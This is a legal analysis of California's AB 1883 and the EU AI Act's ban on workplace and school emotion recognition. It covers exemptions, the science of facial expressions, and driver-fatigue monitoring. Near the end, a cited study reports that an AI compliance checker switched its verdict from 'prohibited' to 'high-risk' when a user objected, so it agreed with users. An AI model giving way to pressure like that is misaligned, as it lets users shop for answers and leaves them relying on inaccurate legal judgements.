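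The definition probably covers staff surveys too, as opponents pointed out in April. But a vendor could try to avoid the ban by having its AI tool report only group results, such as the average mood of a 200-person department, because the tool might then not infer "an individual's" emotional state.

The definition of neural data covers measurements of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves running to the rest of the body), but leaves out anything "inferred from nonneural information". It therefore includes a headband's recordings of electrical activity in the brain, but not a program's guess from typing speed that someone is tired. Skin conductance is less clear, because nerves control the sweat glands but the sensor measures the skin.

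This half of the ban covers collection, so it applies whether the employer wants to know about emotions, concentration or tiredness. Emotiv, which makes brain-sensing headsets, has told employers that understanding a worker's "true mental and cognitive state" is the key to a better return on investment. An employer who bought headsets for that purpose could not avoid the ban by arguing that concentration is not an emotion.

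The tool must still use AI. The April and May versions banned any surveillance tool from collecting neural data. Since July, the bill has covered only tools that use AI, and the final wording links the AI to the collection of the data. A sensor usually collects the signal and software interprets it afterwards, so a vendor could argue that its AI only analyses neural data that ordinary electronics have collected. A court might reject that argument, but a vendor could not have made it under the May version.

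### The safety clause

In April, legislators added a safety clause to reassure opponents that they were not banning surveillance technology in general. The clause let employers use surveillance tools to ensure safety, as long as the tools contained no AI that made inferences or predictions based on a worker's "emotional, gait, neural data" or several other listed kinds of information. An employer could use cameras to prevent accidents, but could not justify AI emotion inference as a safety measure.

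The Senate deleted that condition in July. The final clause allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. There are two ways to read it:

- As an exemption, the clause allows any surveillance tool that an employer uses to ensure safety, including one that infers emotions. The words after "or otherwise" deal separately with tools used for other purposes.
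- As a clarification, the clause allows a surveillance tool for safety or any other purpose only if the tool falls outside the ban. Safety then gives no permission to infer emotions.

The wording favours an exemption for safety uses. If the condition also applied to them, the words "to ensure safety" would be redundant, since a tool outside the ban is legal anyway. The deletion supports the same reading, because legislators removed an explicit limit. HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, also reported that the law would permit the use of surveillance tools to ensure safety.

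The case for a clarification rests on the clause's history and the law's purpose. The April clause was a reassurance, and Bryan was shortening a list of prohibitions in July, so the drafters may have cut the condition because it referred to gait and other matters no longer in the bill. Exempting any employer who mentions safety could also defeat the ban, and California courts tend to read labour protections broadly and exceptions to them narrowly.

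The summaries give no clear answer. Each version of a California bill opens with a digest by the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's lawyers. The July digest described use "to ensure safety" as exempt. The August digest omitted those words, although the clause had not changed. The final digest describes only the federal carve-out as an exemption. The Assembly's summary of the Senate's amendments lists even a change to where cases may be brought, but does not mention the removal of the condition on safety uses.

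The final text does not state the April limit, so a court would have to infer it from the rest of the law. In April, the Assembly privacy committee discussed the SmartCap, a headband system that the mining technology company Wenco sells to detect fatigue from brainwaves. Wenco also offers employers an application for reporting and monitoring the data. If the SmartCap's AI counts as collecting neural data, the April version would have banned it despite its safety purpose. Under the final text, a mine could use it if the clause is an exemption but not if it is a clarification.

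An employer could go much further under the exemption reading. Fresno County argued that the bill would impede its handling of workplace violence threats. A county that screened its employees' voices for anger could now say it did so to prevent violence. The clause does not require the county to show that the screening works, that no milder method would do, or that managers will keep the scores out of appraisals.

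### Defence contractors and medical uses

The other exemption is drafted much more tightly. It covers the development of aircraft for the national airspace, and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only to operations covered by a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, and only where using the tool is "reasonably necessary" to comply.

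Suppose a company builds military satellites in one building and civilian televisions in the next. It could monitor the brain activity of staff in the first building if a federal contract made that reasonably necessary, but not in the second. An airline could not use this exemption to monitor its pilots, because it covers developing aircraft, not flying them. If the drafters had put the same necessity test in the safety clause, employers would have had to justify each safety use.

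The federal exemption first appeared in the May version, after the bill passed through the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The analyses do not identify who requested it or give an example of a federal rule that would require an employer to read emotions or collect neural data. The registered opponents included manufacturers' and technology associations but no group specifically representing aerospace or defence companies.

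Neither the final text nor any earlier version contains a medical exemption. The business coalition's list of uses worth protecting included no medical example, though hospitals and health care districts were among the opponents. A hospital that used AI to monitor its nurses' stress as part of their treatment would therefore have to argue that it was ensuring safety. A device that an autistic employee buys to interpret colleagues' expressions should be legal, because the law binds only employers. If her employer supplies the device to help her do her job, the employer may be using AI to recognise the emotions of its other employees.

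## What counts as inferring an emotion, from what data, and where?

California's legislators deleted the definition of emotion recognition from AB 1883 before passing it. The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition but not "emotion". Most of the available detail about the limits of the EU ban comes from the Guidelines, in which the European Commission explains the provision phrase by phrase and gives short examples of what is and isn't banned.

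### Emotions, expressions and physical states

The Commission wants regulators to read "emotion" widely. The eleven examples in Recital 18, such as anger and amusement, are not a complete list, and the Commission adds anxiety and boredom. It also tries to stop companies from avoiding the ban by using synonyms. If software concludes from a worker's face or voice that she has an "angry attitude", the ban applies as it would to anger.

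Recital 18 limits this wide reading by excluding obvious expressions and physical states. A system may record a frown or a raised voice, but it may not infer from them what the worker feels. The Commission's examples of forbidden inferences include software that takes the lack of a smile to mean that an employee is angry with customers.

This leaves open who has to draw the conclusion. For example, a hotel's cameras could count how often each receptionist smiles, and the manager could list those with low counts as unhappy. The software only counts smiles. But Recital 18 exempts the detection of expressions unless they "are used for" identifying or inferring emotions, and it does not specify that the software must be the one using them. A regulator could argue that the hotel installed the counter to judge feelings. The hotel could reply that the Act governs AI systems and that the manager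 made the judgement.

Physical states include pain, fatigue and, in one of the Commission's examples, being sick. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that these are hard to separate from emotions, because pain and fatigue also produce expressions that can be mistaken for emotions. Half-closed eyes may mean a bad night's sleep or sadness. The law classifies systems by the conclusion they are meant to reach, so a program that reports "tired" probably stays outside the ban even when it has actually detected sadness. Conversely, the Commission objects to devices that measure employees' stress levels to gauge their anxiety, so a purely bodily measurement can lead to a forbidden conclusion.

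The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Guidelines do not distinguish mood from emotion, so it is unclear whether the ban covers software that detects a bad mood. A wide reading suggests that it does. Researchers offer little help because they do not agree on what an emotion is, as Kolman (2025) notes in *The regulation of emotion recognition systems in the EU*, a law thesis at the University of Vienna.

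Some systems score valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is) instead of naming emotions. A regulator who follows the Guidelines would probably reject a vendor's argument that these scores are not emotions, because the Commission says that exam software falls under the ban if it detects "emotional arousal".

It is less clear whether attention counts as an emotion. According to the Commission, a school may not use "an emotion recognition AI system" to infer its students' interest and attention. That example concerns a system already classed as emotion recognition, so it does not show whether software that reports only attention belongs in that class. Most people would not call attention an emotion. Parliament's phrase "states of mind" would have settled the question, but the negotiators dropped it.

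Intentions raise a different problem, because the ban does not mention them. The Commission interprets it as covering them anyway, and so does the Dutch data protection authority, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines explains what an intention is. The Commission's nearest example is a system that infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent, which combines a present feeling with a prediction. The Forum gives a clearer example, software that predicts from an employee's face in meetings that she plans to resign. If a court read Article 5 literally, that software would escape the ban but still be high-risk, because the definition used for the high-risk tier includes intentions.

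The Commission also extends the ban to identifying an emotion, which it regards as a step in inferring one. Otherwise, a vendor whose product matches recordings against a simple template for anger could claim that the product infers nothing.

### What psychologists know about faces

The law allows software to detect a frown but forbids it to infer that the person is angry. Psychologists have long disputed whether anyone can reliably make that inference.

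Charles Darwin argued that emotional expressions are innate, and later theorists proposed a small set of universal emotions, each with its own display. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, recounts how researchers then developed the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of muscle movements called action units. Raised cheeks and lip corners, for instance, came to count as cues for happiness. The catalogue fits well with the legal distinction between a program that detects an expression, such as raised lip corners, and one that infers an emotion, such as happiness.

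In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues from psychology, neuroscience and computer science reviewed the evidence for this approach. They examined the common belief that six emotions (anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise) each have a distinctive facial expression, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They asked four things of the evidence:

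- Reliability: do people who feel the emotion usually make the face?
- Specificity: is the face rare when people feel something else?
- Generalisability: does the link hold across cultures and situations?
- Validity: was the person really in the emotional state that the researchers assumed?

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, reports that the evidence did not meet these criteria. In one finding it describes, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the face that the theory assigns to fear as a sign that the person intended to attack.

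Recital 44 lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among the technology's shortcomings. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the review's four criteria, and the Commission cites the review in a footnote.

Most research from 2025 and 2026 has similar findings. *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) analysed 35,410 facial actions by 163 people describing emotional events from their lives, and tested for links to 22 positive emotions. Five of the emotions, including admiration, had no specific facial action. Nine others did not significantly involve smiling. For example, people turned their heads when interested and raised their chins when determined. Software that relies on smiles to detect positive emotions would miss all fourteen.

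Some negative emotions leave no clear trace either. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, also from 2026, fear, anger and several others come with a facial expression, but envy, jealousy and regret seem to have none of their own. Shame, which Recital 18 names as an emotion, involves the body but not the face.

People also sometimes show the opposite of what they feel for social reasons, according to *From seeing to showing*, a 2026 review of the few neuroscience studies on how people produce expressions. The same stimulus produces different expressions in different people, and in the same person at different times.

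A high accuracy score does not necessarily answer these objections. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) distinguishes how predictably faces correspond to feelings from how people perceive faces. Software trained on faces labelled by people learns how people label faces. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (2026) warns that these labels may reflect shared habits, since people agree about as well on the "emotion" in neutral faces and even in letters of the alphabet. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 90% accuracy when its software only agrees with the labellers 90% of the time.

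Measurements of anxiety and stress have the same weakness. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions*, a 2026 review, says that a label such as "stress" must specify whether it stands for a questionnaire score, a clinical assessment, the person's own report or a condition that experimenters created. It also describes a study of depressed patients in which human coders found less of the movement used in smiling when depression was more severe, but the difference measured by software was not statistically significant.

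When people in small indigenous societies describe faces in their own words, they agree with outsiders only on valence and arousal. But *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) argues that facial patterns linked to specific emotions go beyond these two dimensions, and that sensitive cameras and better statistics may detect patterns that people miss. If this holds up, the strongest form of the sceptics' case is wrong. Even then, a pattern found across many recordings would be far from enough to judge reliably what one worker is feeling at a given moment.

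Some developers acknowledge this. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) proposes a new method for recognising emotions from faces, but its ethics statement says that expressions are "not a reliable or universal proxy" for what people feel.

### Banning something that may not work

EU lawmakers banned AI systems that infer emotions partly because they doubted that AI systems can do so. A literal reading of the ban would therefore give every vendor a defence. A company could cite Recital 44 and many psychology papers to argue that no product, including its own, infers emotions.

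Inferring most naturally means drawing a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. A doctor who diagnoses the wrong illness has still made a diagnosis. The Act's definition supports this reading, since it covers systems "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions and does not require them to succeed. The Commission takes the same approach to the neighbouring ban on sorting people into sensitive categories. One of its examples is a system that "claims to be capable of" deducing someone's race from their voice.

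The Commission is less careful about emotions. In a footnote to the Guidelines, it suggests that the ban applies to placing a system on the market if the technology "is capable of inferring emotions". Here "capable" has to mean something like able to produce a conclusion about emotions, whether or not the conclusion is correct. If the system had to get the emotion right, the ban would cover accurate products but not inaccurate ones, which cannot have been the intention.

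On that reading, the ban depends heavily on what a vendor claims its product does. This is awkward for the law because scientific doubt gives vendors a respectable reason to claim less. A company that sells an anger score falls under the ban, but it can sell the same score as a measure of vocal intensity and say that it is only being honest about the limits of the science.

Doubt about accuracy cannot be the only reason for the ban, since the Act allows the same technology in shops and airports as a high-risk system. The other reason is the weak position of workers and students, which would still apply even if the technology became accurate. In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) makes a related distinction between a wrong inference and a correct one that someone exploits coercively. A false anger score can unfairly cost a worker her bonus, while an accurate one gives her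 employer information she chose not to reveal.

### The biometric condition

The biometric condition appears only in the Act's definition, Article 3(39). The Commission reads it into the ban for consistency, because the high-risk and transparency rules for emotion recognition both depend on that definition.

There are good arguments for limiting the ban to biometric data. Recital 44 mentions biometric data when it describes how these systems can discriminate and intrude. Without the condition, scoring staff emails for anger would be illegal, while the same software applied to customers' emails would not count as emotion recognition. A narrow reading also suits a rule with such high fines.

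The argument against limiting the ban on emotion recognition to biometric data is that the ban's text in Article 5 does not mention such data. Lawmakers wrote that limit into the next ban in the list, on sorting people into sensitive categories, so they could have written it here too. The Act also treats workers and students as the people least able to refuse, so a stricter rule for them would not be surprising. Finally, the Commission uses the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system selectively, borrowing "identify" and "intentions" to widen the ban and "biometric data" to narrow it. A court could accept some of these borrowings and reject others.

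Developers already rely on the condition. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) presents software that predicts a speaker's next emotion in a conversation. The researchers mostly tested inference from text alone, and the paper's ethics section notes that the Act does not categorically cover that kind of inference.

Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score that classes a job applicant as emotionally unstable. In one version the score comes from a wearable device that records neural signals, and in the other it comes from the applicant's writing and old online posts. The score, its accuracy and the hiring decision are the same in both. On the Commission's reading, the AI Act can treat the two cases differently because the data come from different sources, though other provisions may still regulate the second.

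The Commission reads the biometric data condition broadly, counting data from faces, voices, gait, eye movements, heartbeats, brain activity and typing rhythm. The ban therefore stops an employer from using AI to infer anger from how an employee types, but not from what she types. The Guidelines exclude all inference that does not use biometric data, not just judging an article's tone.

A second dispute concerns what "biometric" means. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, uses the word only for data that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person, as a fingerprint does. The AI Act's definition omits that requirement. A program that tracks the corners of a worker's mouth but cannot identify her therefore processes biometric data under the AI Act but not necessarily under the GDPR. The Commission accepts this and holds that each definition applies within its own law.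 Kolman reads the AI Act the same way and considers the wider definition helpful because it brings more emotion recognition systems under the Act.

The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the Commission has overlooked Recital 14 of the AI Act, which says "biometric data" should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's concept. If that includes the GDPR's requirement that the data can identify a person, the ban would not cover systems that read emotions without being able to identify anyone. A court would probably avoid this result, because it would leave the emotion rules with little to regulate, but a vendor could still cite the recital to argue that its system is not banned.

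The GDPR's narrower definition of biometric data matters in practice because the law gives special protection to biometric data that identifies people. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ruled on Budapest Bank's use of AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data but, Future of Privacy Forum reports, still ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

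The ban also concerns the emotions of "a natural person", meaning an individual. The Commission therefore excludes crowd software that measures the general noise and mood at a station, but includes software that reports the "emotional tone" of a hybrid team from voices and faces on a video call. The difference seems to be that the second system analyses each person's face and voice to produce the group result.

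### Workplaces and education institutions

The Commission defines a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer or another organisation they belong to. This includes factories, shops, museums, cars and temporary sites. The definition covers contractors, trainees, volunteers and the self-employed as well as employees. A home office also fits, and the Dutch authority explicitly mentions home working, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

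The Commission applies the ban to job applicants, even though they do not have a workplace yet. It reasons that the Act's other employment rules also cover recruitment, and that applicants are in a weak position too. The wording of Article 5 supports this reading, since it refers to "the areas of workplace and education institutions" and not simply to workplaces. An employer in the EU therefore may not use AI to score candidates' tone of voice in video interviews, whereas California's final text seems to protect only people already employed.

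The Commission then makes an allowance that has no clear basis in the article. A call centre may use emotion recognition on its own staff for personal training, as long as the results do not reach human resources and cannot affect the employee's assessment, promotion or working relationship. A school may use it in role-play to train actors or teachers if the results cannot influence grades or certificates. The only exemption in Article 5 is for medical or safety reasons, which do not include training. The Commission is presumably relying on the purpose of the ban, since a score can do little harm if nobody with power over the person sees it. But a trainee whose supervisor sits in on the session may not be sure who sees the score, and a court might refuse to create an exemption that lawmakers left out.

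The ban depends on whose emotions a system is meant to read as well as where it is used. A supermarket may not track its cashiers' happiness, but the ban does not stop it from using cameras to infer that a customer is about to commit a robbery, provided that it does not track employees and has sufficient safeguards. In a stadium, software that looks for aggression among spectators will inevitably also scan the faces of security staff. The Commission considers such a system outside the ban because staff are not its main target, but the operator must try to avoid screening them and ensure that the system does not harm them.

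For education, the Commission includes public and private institutions at every level, vocational schools, continuing training and online courses. It also includes applicants who take admissions tests. Its examples show how the same product can move in and out of the ban:

| Product | Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Language app that recognises emotions | A learner chooses it for herself | Her school requires her to use it |
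| Eye-tracking in an online exam | It reports where the student is looking | It also reports anxiety or emotional arousal |
| Software that monitors online lectures | It detects students talking to each other | It also detects their interest or anxiety |

The language app on the left is still a high-risk system, because it reads emotions in a setting that the ban does not cover. The examples don't cover cases between choosing to use the app and being required to, such as when a teacher recommends it or gives extra credit for using it. The Commission adds that education institutions normally have official accreditation and may award certificates. Many online learning companies award certificates without accreditation, and it is not obvious whether they count as education institutions.

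The exam example is harder to apply in practice because the student sees the same camera and warning light whether the software reports gaze alone or gaze and anxiety. Only someone with access to the software's output or settings can tell whether the exam is lawful.

### One webcam signal, four descriptions

An insurance company might monitor its claims handlers through their webcams while they work from home. The software might detect that one handler's brows are lowered, her eyelids are drooping and she has looked away from the screen several times. The company could buy a product that turns these measurements into any of the following reports.

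| Report | Under the EU ban | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Frowned 14 times this hour" | Outside | A frown is an obvious expression, as long as it does not serve to infer an emotion |
| "Tired" | Outside | Recital 18 treats fatigue as a physical state |
| "Low attention" | Disputed | Attention is not clearly an emotion, but the Commission objects to inferring students' attention and employees' boredom |
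| "Frustrated" | Inside | The software infers an emotion from biometric data at work, and no medical or safety reason applies |

The frown report becomes riskier once the company uses it. If the dashboard colours handlers red after ten frowns, with a note defining red as "check in with this person", a regulator could reasonably say that the company is inferring an emotion in two steps. The tiredness report is safer because Recital 18 explicitly excludes fatigue. The recital's best-known example is the drowsy driver, but the exclusion covers fatigue in general, so an insurer that isn't trying to prevent accidents can rely on it too.

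Whether software may report "low attention" depends largely on what the report contains. "Looked away from the screen for 40 seconds" resembles the output of lawful exam software that follows a student's gaze. "Disengaged" is closer to boredom, which the Commission says employers may not measure unless a lack of concentration would pose a specific danger. A careful company would treat a report of "disengaged" as forbidden, though one willing to take more risk would point out that Article 5 mentions only emotions.

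Even the lawful reports are subject to other rules. Software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance can be high-risk under the Act's separate entry on employment, and the GDPR applies to all four reports.

Nothing in the video shows which of these descriptions is right. The handler may be annoyed with a customer, short of sleep, thinking hard or bothered by sunlight on her screen. Whether a product is legal does not depend on which of these is true, so the product that makes the boldest guess is illegal, while the others, which may be just as wrong about her, can stay on the market.

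### Do people and models classify cases the same way?

Several research teams have tested how well people or software classify AI systems under the Act. None has asked many lawyers or regulators to judge the same borderline emotion cases and measured how often they agree, which would be the most useful test.

The closest study of practitioners is *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), in which 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff classified AI systems using an online questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of them do it. At the question about prohibited practices, several of these participants thought about how someone might misuse their system rather than about its intended use, and often misclassified it as a result. They had some reason to think about misuse, because an employer who uses a harmless product to read emotions does break the ban.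 But the provider has to classify the product by its intended use.

Of the other 67 participants, who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Those who explained their difficulty most often cited the question about other EU product laws. The study did not focus specifically on emotion recognition.

Companies without lawyers can also turn to free online compliance checkers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, using workplace emotion recognition as its example of a prohibited system. Ten covered the Act's bans. None checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent, so a user who misunderstands "biometric" gets a confident-looking result based on the mistake. When the researchers described the workplace emotion system to one checker, it advised them to choose another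 area of application or limit the system's use.

One of the checkers, which runs on a general chatbot, wrongly called a system prohibited when it used GPT-4o and correctly called the same system high-risk when it used the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, it first answered "prohibited" and switched to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right, but Tao and colleagues treat the switch as a sign that the checker tends to agree with users, and warn that companies could keep asking until they get the answer they want.

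Results on simpler cases look better. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, built 339 scenarios and tested a language model that could look up the text of the Act. It scored 0.87 on prohibited systems, where 1 means it found every such case and raised no false alarms. But another model had written the prohibited scenarios, with instructions to make them explicit violations. A high score shows that software can recognise a webcam that tracks anger in an office, but gives little idea of how the software would treat "low attention".

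Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine leading models turn ten EU provisions, including Article 5, into logical decision trees. To find hard cases, they then searched by computer for situations in which two trees gave different answers. One such case involved the neighbouring ban on using biometric data to sort people by race. Four models' trees applied the ban to a system sold to police forces and four did not, because the models had interpreted the exception for law enforcement differently. Legal commentators also disagree about the wording of that exception.

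The researchers gave the models only the text of each article, without definitions, recitals or guidelines. For emotion recognition, that would remove most of the distinctions described above. Article 5(1)(f) alone does not mention biometric data, exclude fatigue or smiles, or include job applicants. A model or manager reading only the ban would treat software that scores staff emails for anger as prohibited, although the Commission places it outside the ban.

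## When does a medical or safety reason make a banned inference lawful?

An employer whose software infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices can still stay within the EU ban by having a medical or safety reason. Article 5 does not define either word. Most of the limits come from eight paragraphs of the Guidelines, where the European Commission argues for a narrow reading because the Act aims at a high level of protection for fundamental rights. It sets four main conditions:

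- Therapeutic use means the use of a CE-marked medical device. (The CE mark is a maker's declaration that its product meets EU requirements.) Monitoring general wellbeing does not qualify.
- Safety means protecting life and health. Preventing theft or fraud does not qualify.
- The use must be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on its duration, its scale and the people it covers. The employer's own "needs" do not settle what is necessary, and a less intrusive method takes priority if it would achieve the same purpose.
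- The employer may not use the data for anything else.

The Commission suggests safeguards such as getting a written expert opinion on the specific use before it begins. In a footnote, it adds that employers must consult workers or their representatives, and that data protection law will also require consent. Requiring consent is awkward because lawmakers banned these systems partly on the ground that workers are in a weak position to refuse them.

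Of these conditions, Article 5 includes only the medical and safety reasons. A court would probably accept the necessity test, which fits the word "strictly" in Recital 44, but it might hesitate to fine an employer merely for lacking an expert opinion.

The same article contains a much tighter exemption for police, who may use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. They need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, and they must assess the effect on fundamental rights and notify regulators of each use. An employer who reads emotions for safety reasons decides for itself whether its use is exempt.

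### Burnout and depression

The Commission does not accept burnout detection as a medical reason. A system intended to detect burnout or depression in a workplace or school remains banned, as does one that assesses motivation or job satisfaction.

The objection seems to be to employers and schools looking for depression among people who depend on them. The Guidelines do treat detecting depression as medical, since they list it among the uses of emotion recognition in health care. They also place a doctor who uses emotion recognition while examining a patient outside the ban, even though the examination takes place in the doctor's workplace.

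These examples don't clearly cover a company doctor. Suppose a bank clerk who can't sleep sees the bank's doctor, who analyses her voice with a CE-marked device that screens for depression. This is a medical examination with a certified device, but it also detects depression in an employee at work. The sensible reading is that the burnout example covers only the screening of staff who have not sought treatment, but the Commission did not state that limit.

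A vendor could also argue that it doesn't need the exemption. According to the Guidelines, identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, and depression is an illness. The argument fails if the software first infers sadness and then treats persistent sadness as a symptom. It is stronger if the software was trained directly on recordings of diagnosed patients and outputs only a probability of illness, because a regulator could not then point to a separate step that infers an emotion.

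Employers have mixed motives for using wellbeing tools, which helps explain the Commission's strictness. Wolters Kluwer notes that in offices, corporate wellness programmes are often closely linked to tracking productivity. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), a US advocacy group, described systems that alert supervisors when a worker seems to be in a negative emotional state, and a few that recommend diagnoses or contact mental health professionals. A worker may then have to disclose a condition to explain the alert, and so lose the choice of whom to tell because of a tool meant to help her.

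### Stress, danger and violence

The Act does not state whether stress is an emotion or a physical state. Respondents to a Dutch consultation said it could be either, as could pain and fatigue. Wolters Kluwer infers that the Commission treats stress as an emotion, because the Guidelines forbid general stress monitoring at work and discuss it under the exemption.

The Commission makes an exception where stress or a lack of concentration "would pose a specific danger", for example when workers work with dangerous machines or chemicals. A chemical company could therefore give stress-measuring wristbands to its plant operators but not to its accountants.

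Even the plant operators' wristbands would have to pass the necessity test. A metal press could crush an operator's hand, but a light barrier that stops the press whenever a hand enters it protects calm and panicking operators equally, without recording anything about them. Monitoring stress is easier to justify where the danger comes from a bad decision, for example when someone mixes reactive chemicals by hand. The Commission also warns that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may increase stress at work, in which case the wristband would add to the danger.

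The exemption is harder to apply where a worker's state endangers other people. The Commission's definition of safety isn't limited to the worker's own life and health, so an air traffic controller's stress could count. But a hospital could claim that every stressed nurse endangers patients, and use that to justify monitoring most of its staff all the time. The limits on duration, scale and the people covered are presumably meant to prevent this, though the Commission doesn't apply them to such a case.

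Software meant to prevent violence is an even harder case. A bank may not use emotion recognition to catch tellers who embezzle, because that protects property. But a school that uses it to spot a furious student who is about to attack someone could plausibly say it is protecting life. The Commission classes such software as emotion recognition but does not say whether the safety exemption covers it. The purpose fits the exemption, so the outcome would depend on whether the school could show that the software works and that more staff in the corridors or better counselling would not work as well.

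That would be difficult, since Recital 44 records serious doubts about the science. EPIC also notes that such systems tend to label disabled and neurodivergent students as suspicious, because they may move, express themselves or cope with anxiety differently from most students. Autistic students, whom the medical exemption is meant to help, are therefore among those a safety system is most likely to misjudge.

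### Does help for autistic staff need a certified device?

The European Commission's main example of a lawful medical reason is assistance for autistic employees and students, along with better accessibility for blind and deaf people. A footnote explains that the systems could help them understand the emotions of colleagues and others. This is quite different from treatment, because the software infers the emotions of colleagues who are not patients and helps the user with a conversation without treating a condition.

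It is unclear whether such an aid needs a CE mark as a medical device. The Guidelines require one for "therapeutic uses", and the autism example appears separately, under "medical reasons". There are two ways to fit them together:

- If assistance is a medical reason distinct from therapy, an employer can buy ordinary smart glasses that label facial expressions for an autistic engineer. The certified-device condition then applies only to treatment.
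- If every medical use needs a certified device, the engineer can have only a product that its maker has put through the medical device rules. The EU's Medical Device Regulation does cover products intended to compensate for a disability, so an aid of this kind could qualify, but a maker of general consumer glasses may see no reason to apply.

The first reading is better for the people in the example, and it fits the wording better because the Commission never mentions certification in connection with autism, blindness or deafness. But under this reading, a vendor could describe almost any emotion reader as an aid to understanding colleagues. A sales company might give such glasses to its whole staff and call them an accessibility measure. The necessity test should stop this, because the company would have to justify the glasses for each person who wears them.

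Some accessibility tools can work without the exemption. If a blind employee's earpiece tells her that a colleague is smiling, it reports an obvious expression, which Recital 18 excludes from emotion recognition. But if it tells her that he is amused, it infers an emotion and needs the exemption. The first message may be nearly as useful to her.

The aid also affects colleagues' privacy. If the glasses store a record of who seemed irritated in each meeting, the employer could later obtain it. The ban on reusing data should prevent that, but deleting each label as soon as the user has seen it would protect colleagues better.

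### The allowance for training

The Guidelines also allow emotion recognition for personal training and role-play, which are neither medical nor safety reasons, as long as the results are not shared with human resources and cannot affect the trainee's job or grades.

One argument for the role-play allowance is that a score does little harm if nobody with power over the trainee sees it. The allowance also has some basis in the text, since Article 5 bans inferring "emotions of a natural person". A drama student who acts grief is not grieving, and software that tells her how her face would look to an audience isn't necessarily inferring what she feels. This textual argument does not extend to a call centre agent whose real calls are used for coaching.

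But the Commission insists on reading exceptions narrowly, so it is odd for it to create one. It also rejects other benign aims. The Guidelines ban software that monitors the emotional tone of hybrid teams' video calls, even though it is typically meant to build social awareness and prevent conflict. It isn't obvious why coaching one agent should be treated more leniently than helping a team get along, except that coaching results are easier to keep private.

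Keeping the results private may not be enough either. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, discuss a smartwatch that tracks its user's moods and suggests ways to feel better. The draft calls such inferences intrusive and treats it as irrelevant whether only the user sees the results. The example concerns the high-risk tier, so it doesn't directly contradict the training allowance, but it suggests that the inference is a problem whoever receives the result.

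The conditions are also hard to meet in practice. In a small call centre, the trainer is often the team leader who recommends people for promotion. Even if she keeps the scores to herself, she may send an agent with poor results on more courses and give them fewer difficult customers, which affects the working relationship. The vendor cannot control this, yet its product is lawful only if its customers follow the conditions.

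Vendors might not rely on the training allowance. Before the Guidelines came out, EPIC reported that Retorio, which sells AI coaching for customer service staff, considered its product outside the AI Act because it was only "checking facial expressions". But the product also suggested what emotions other people might see in those expressions, and EPIC argued that this amounts to emotion recognition. Even if EPIC is right, the allowance might permit an employer to use such a tool, which would then be a high-risk system.

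### A camera in a lorry cab

A haulage firm puts a driver-facing camera in each of its lorries to prevent accidents caused by tiredness. The way the software detects tiredness is close to reading moods.

*InCarEmo* (2026) presents a dataset for both emotion recognition and driver monitoring inside vehicles. For fatigue, its developers used software that locates points around the driver's eyes and mouth. They measured how open each eye is by comparing its height with its width:

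eye aspect ratio = (a + b) / 2w

Here a and b are the distances between the upper and lower eyelids at two places, and w is the width of the eye. If the eye is 30 pixels wide and the lids are 9 pixels apart at both places, the ratio is 18/60, or 0.3. If the lids droop until they are 3 pixels apart, the ratio falls to 0.1. The software calculates the share of video frames in which the ratio is below a threshold. A high share means the driver's eyes are closed for long periods. The software detects yawning with a similar ratio for the mouth. A small classifier uses these numbers to classify the driver as tired or not.

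The same video shows the rest of the driver's face, so a second program could use it to score anger or sadness. The firm would not need a new camera and might need only a software update.

The firm can't argue that vehicle law forces it to film drivers' moods, because EU law requires only drowsiness warnings. This requirement has applied to new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2024 (European Commission, 2021). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341*, which sets the technical rules, exempts only vehicles with a maximum design speed of 70 km/h or less. According to the regulation, fatigue accounts for 10–25% of all road crashes in the EU.

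The required system must work without biometric information. It usually monitors how the driver steers and how far the vehicle wanders within its lane, because tired drivers make fewer small corrections and more large, sudden ones. It must warn the driver by level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, defined as "sleepy, some effort to keep awake".

A separate distraction warning became compulsory in new vehicle types in July 2024 and in all new vehicles in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). The warning system may use a camera in the cab but may not identify the driver.

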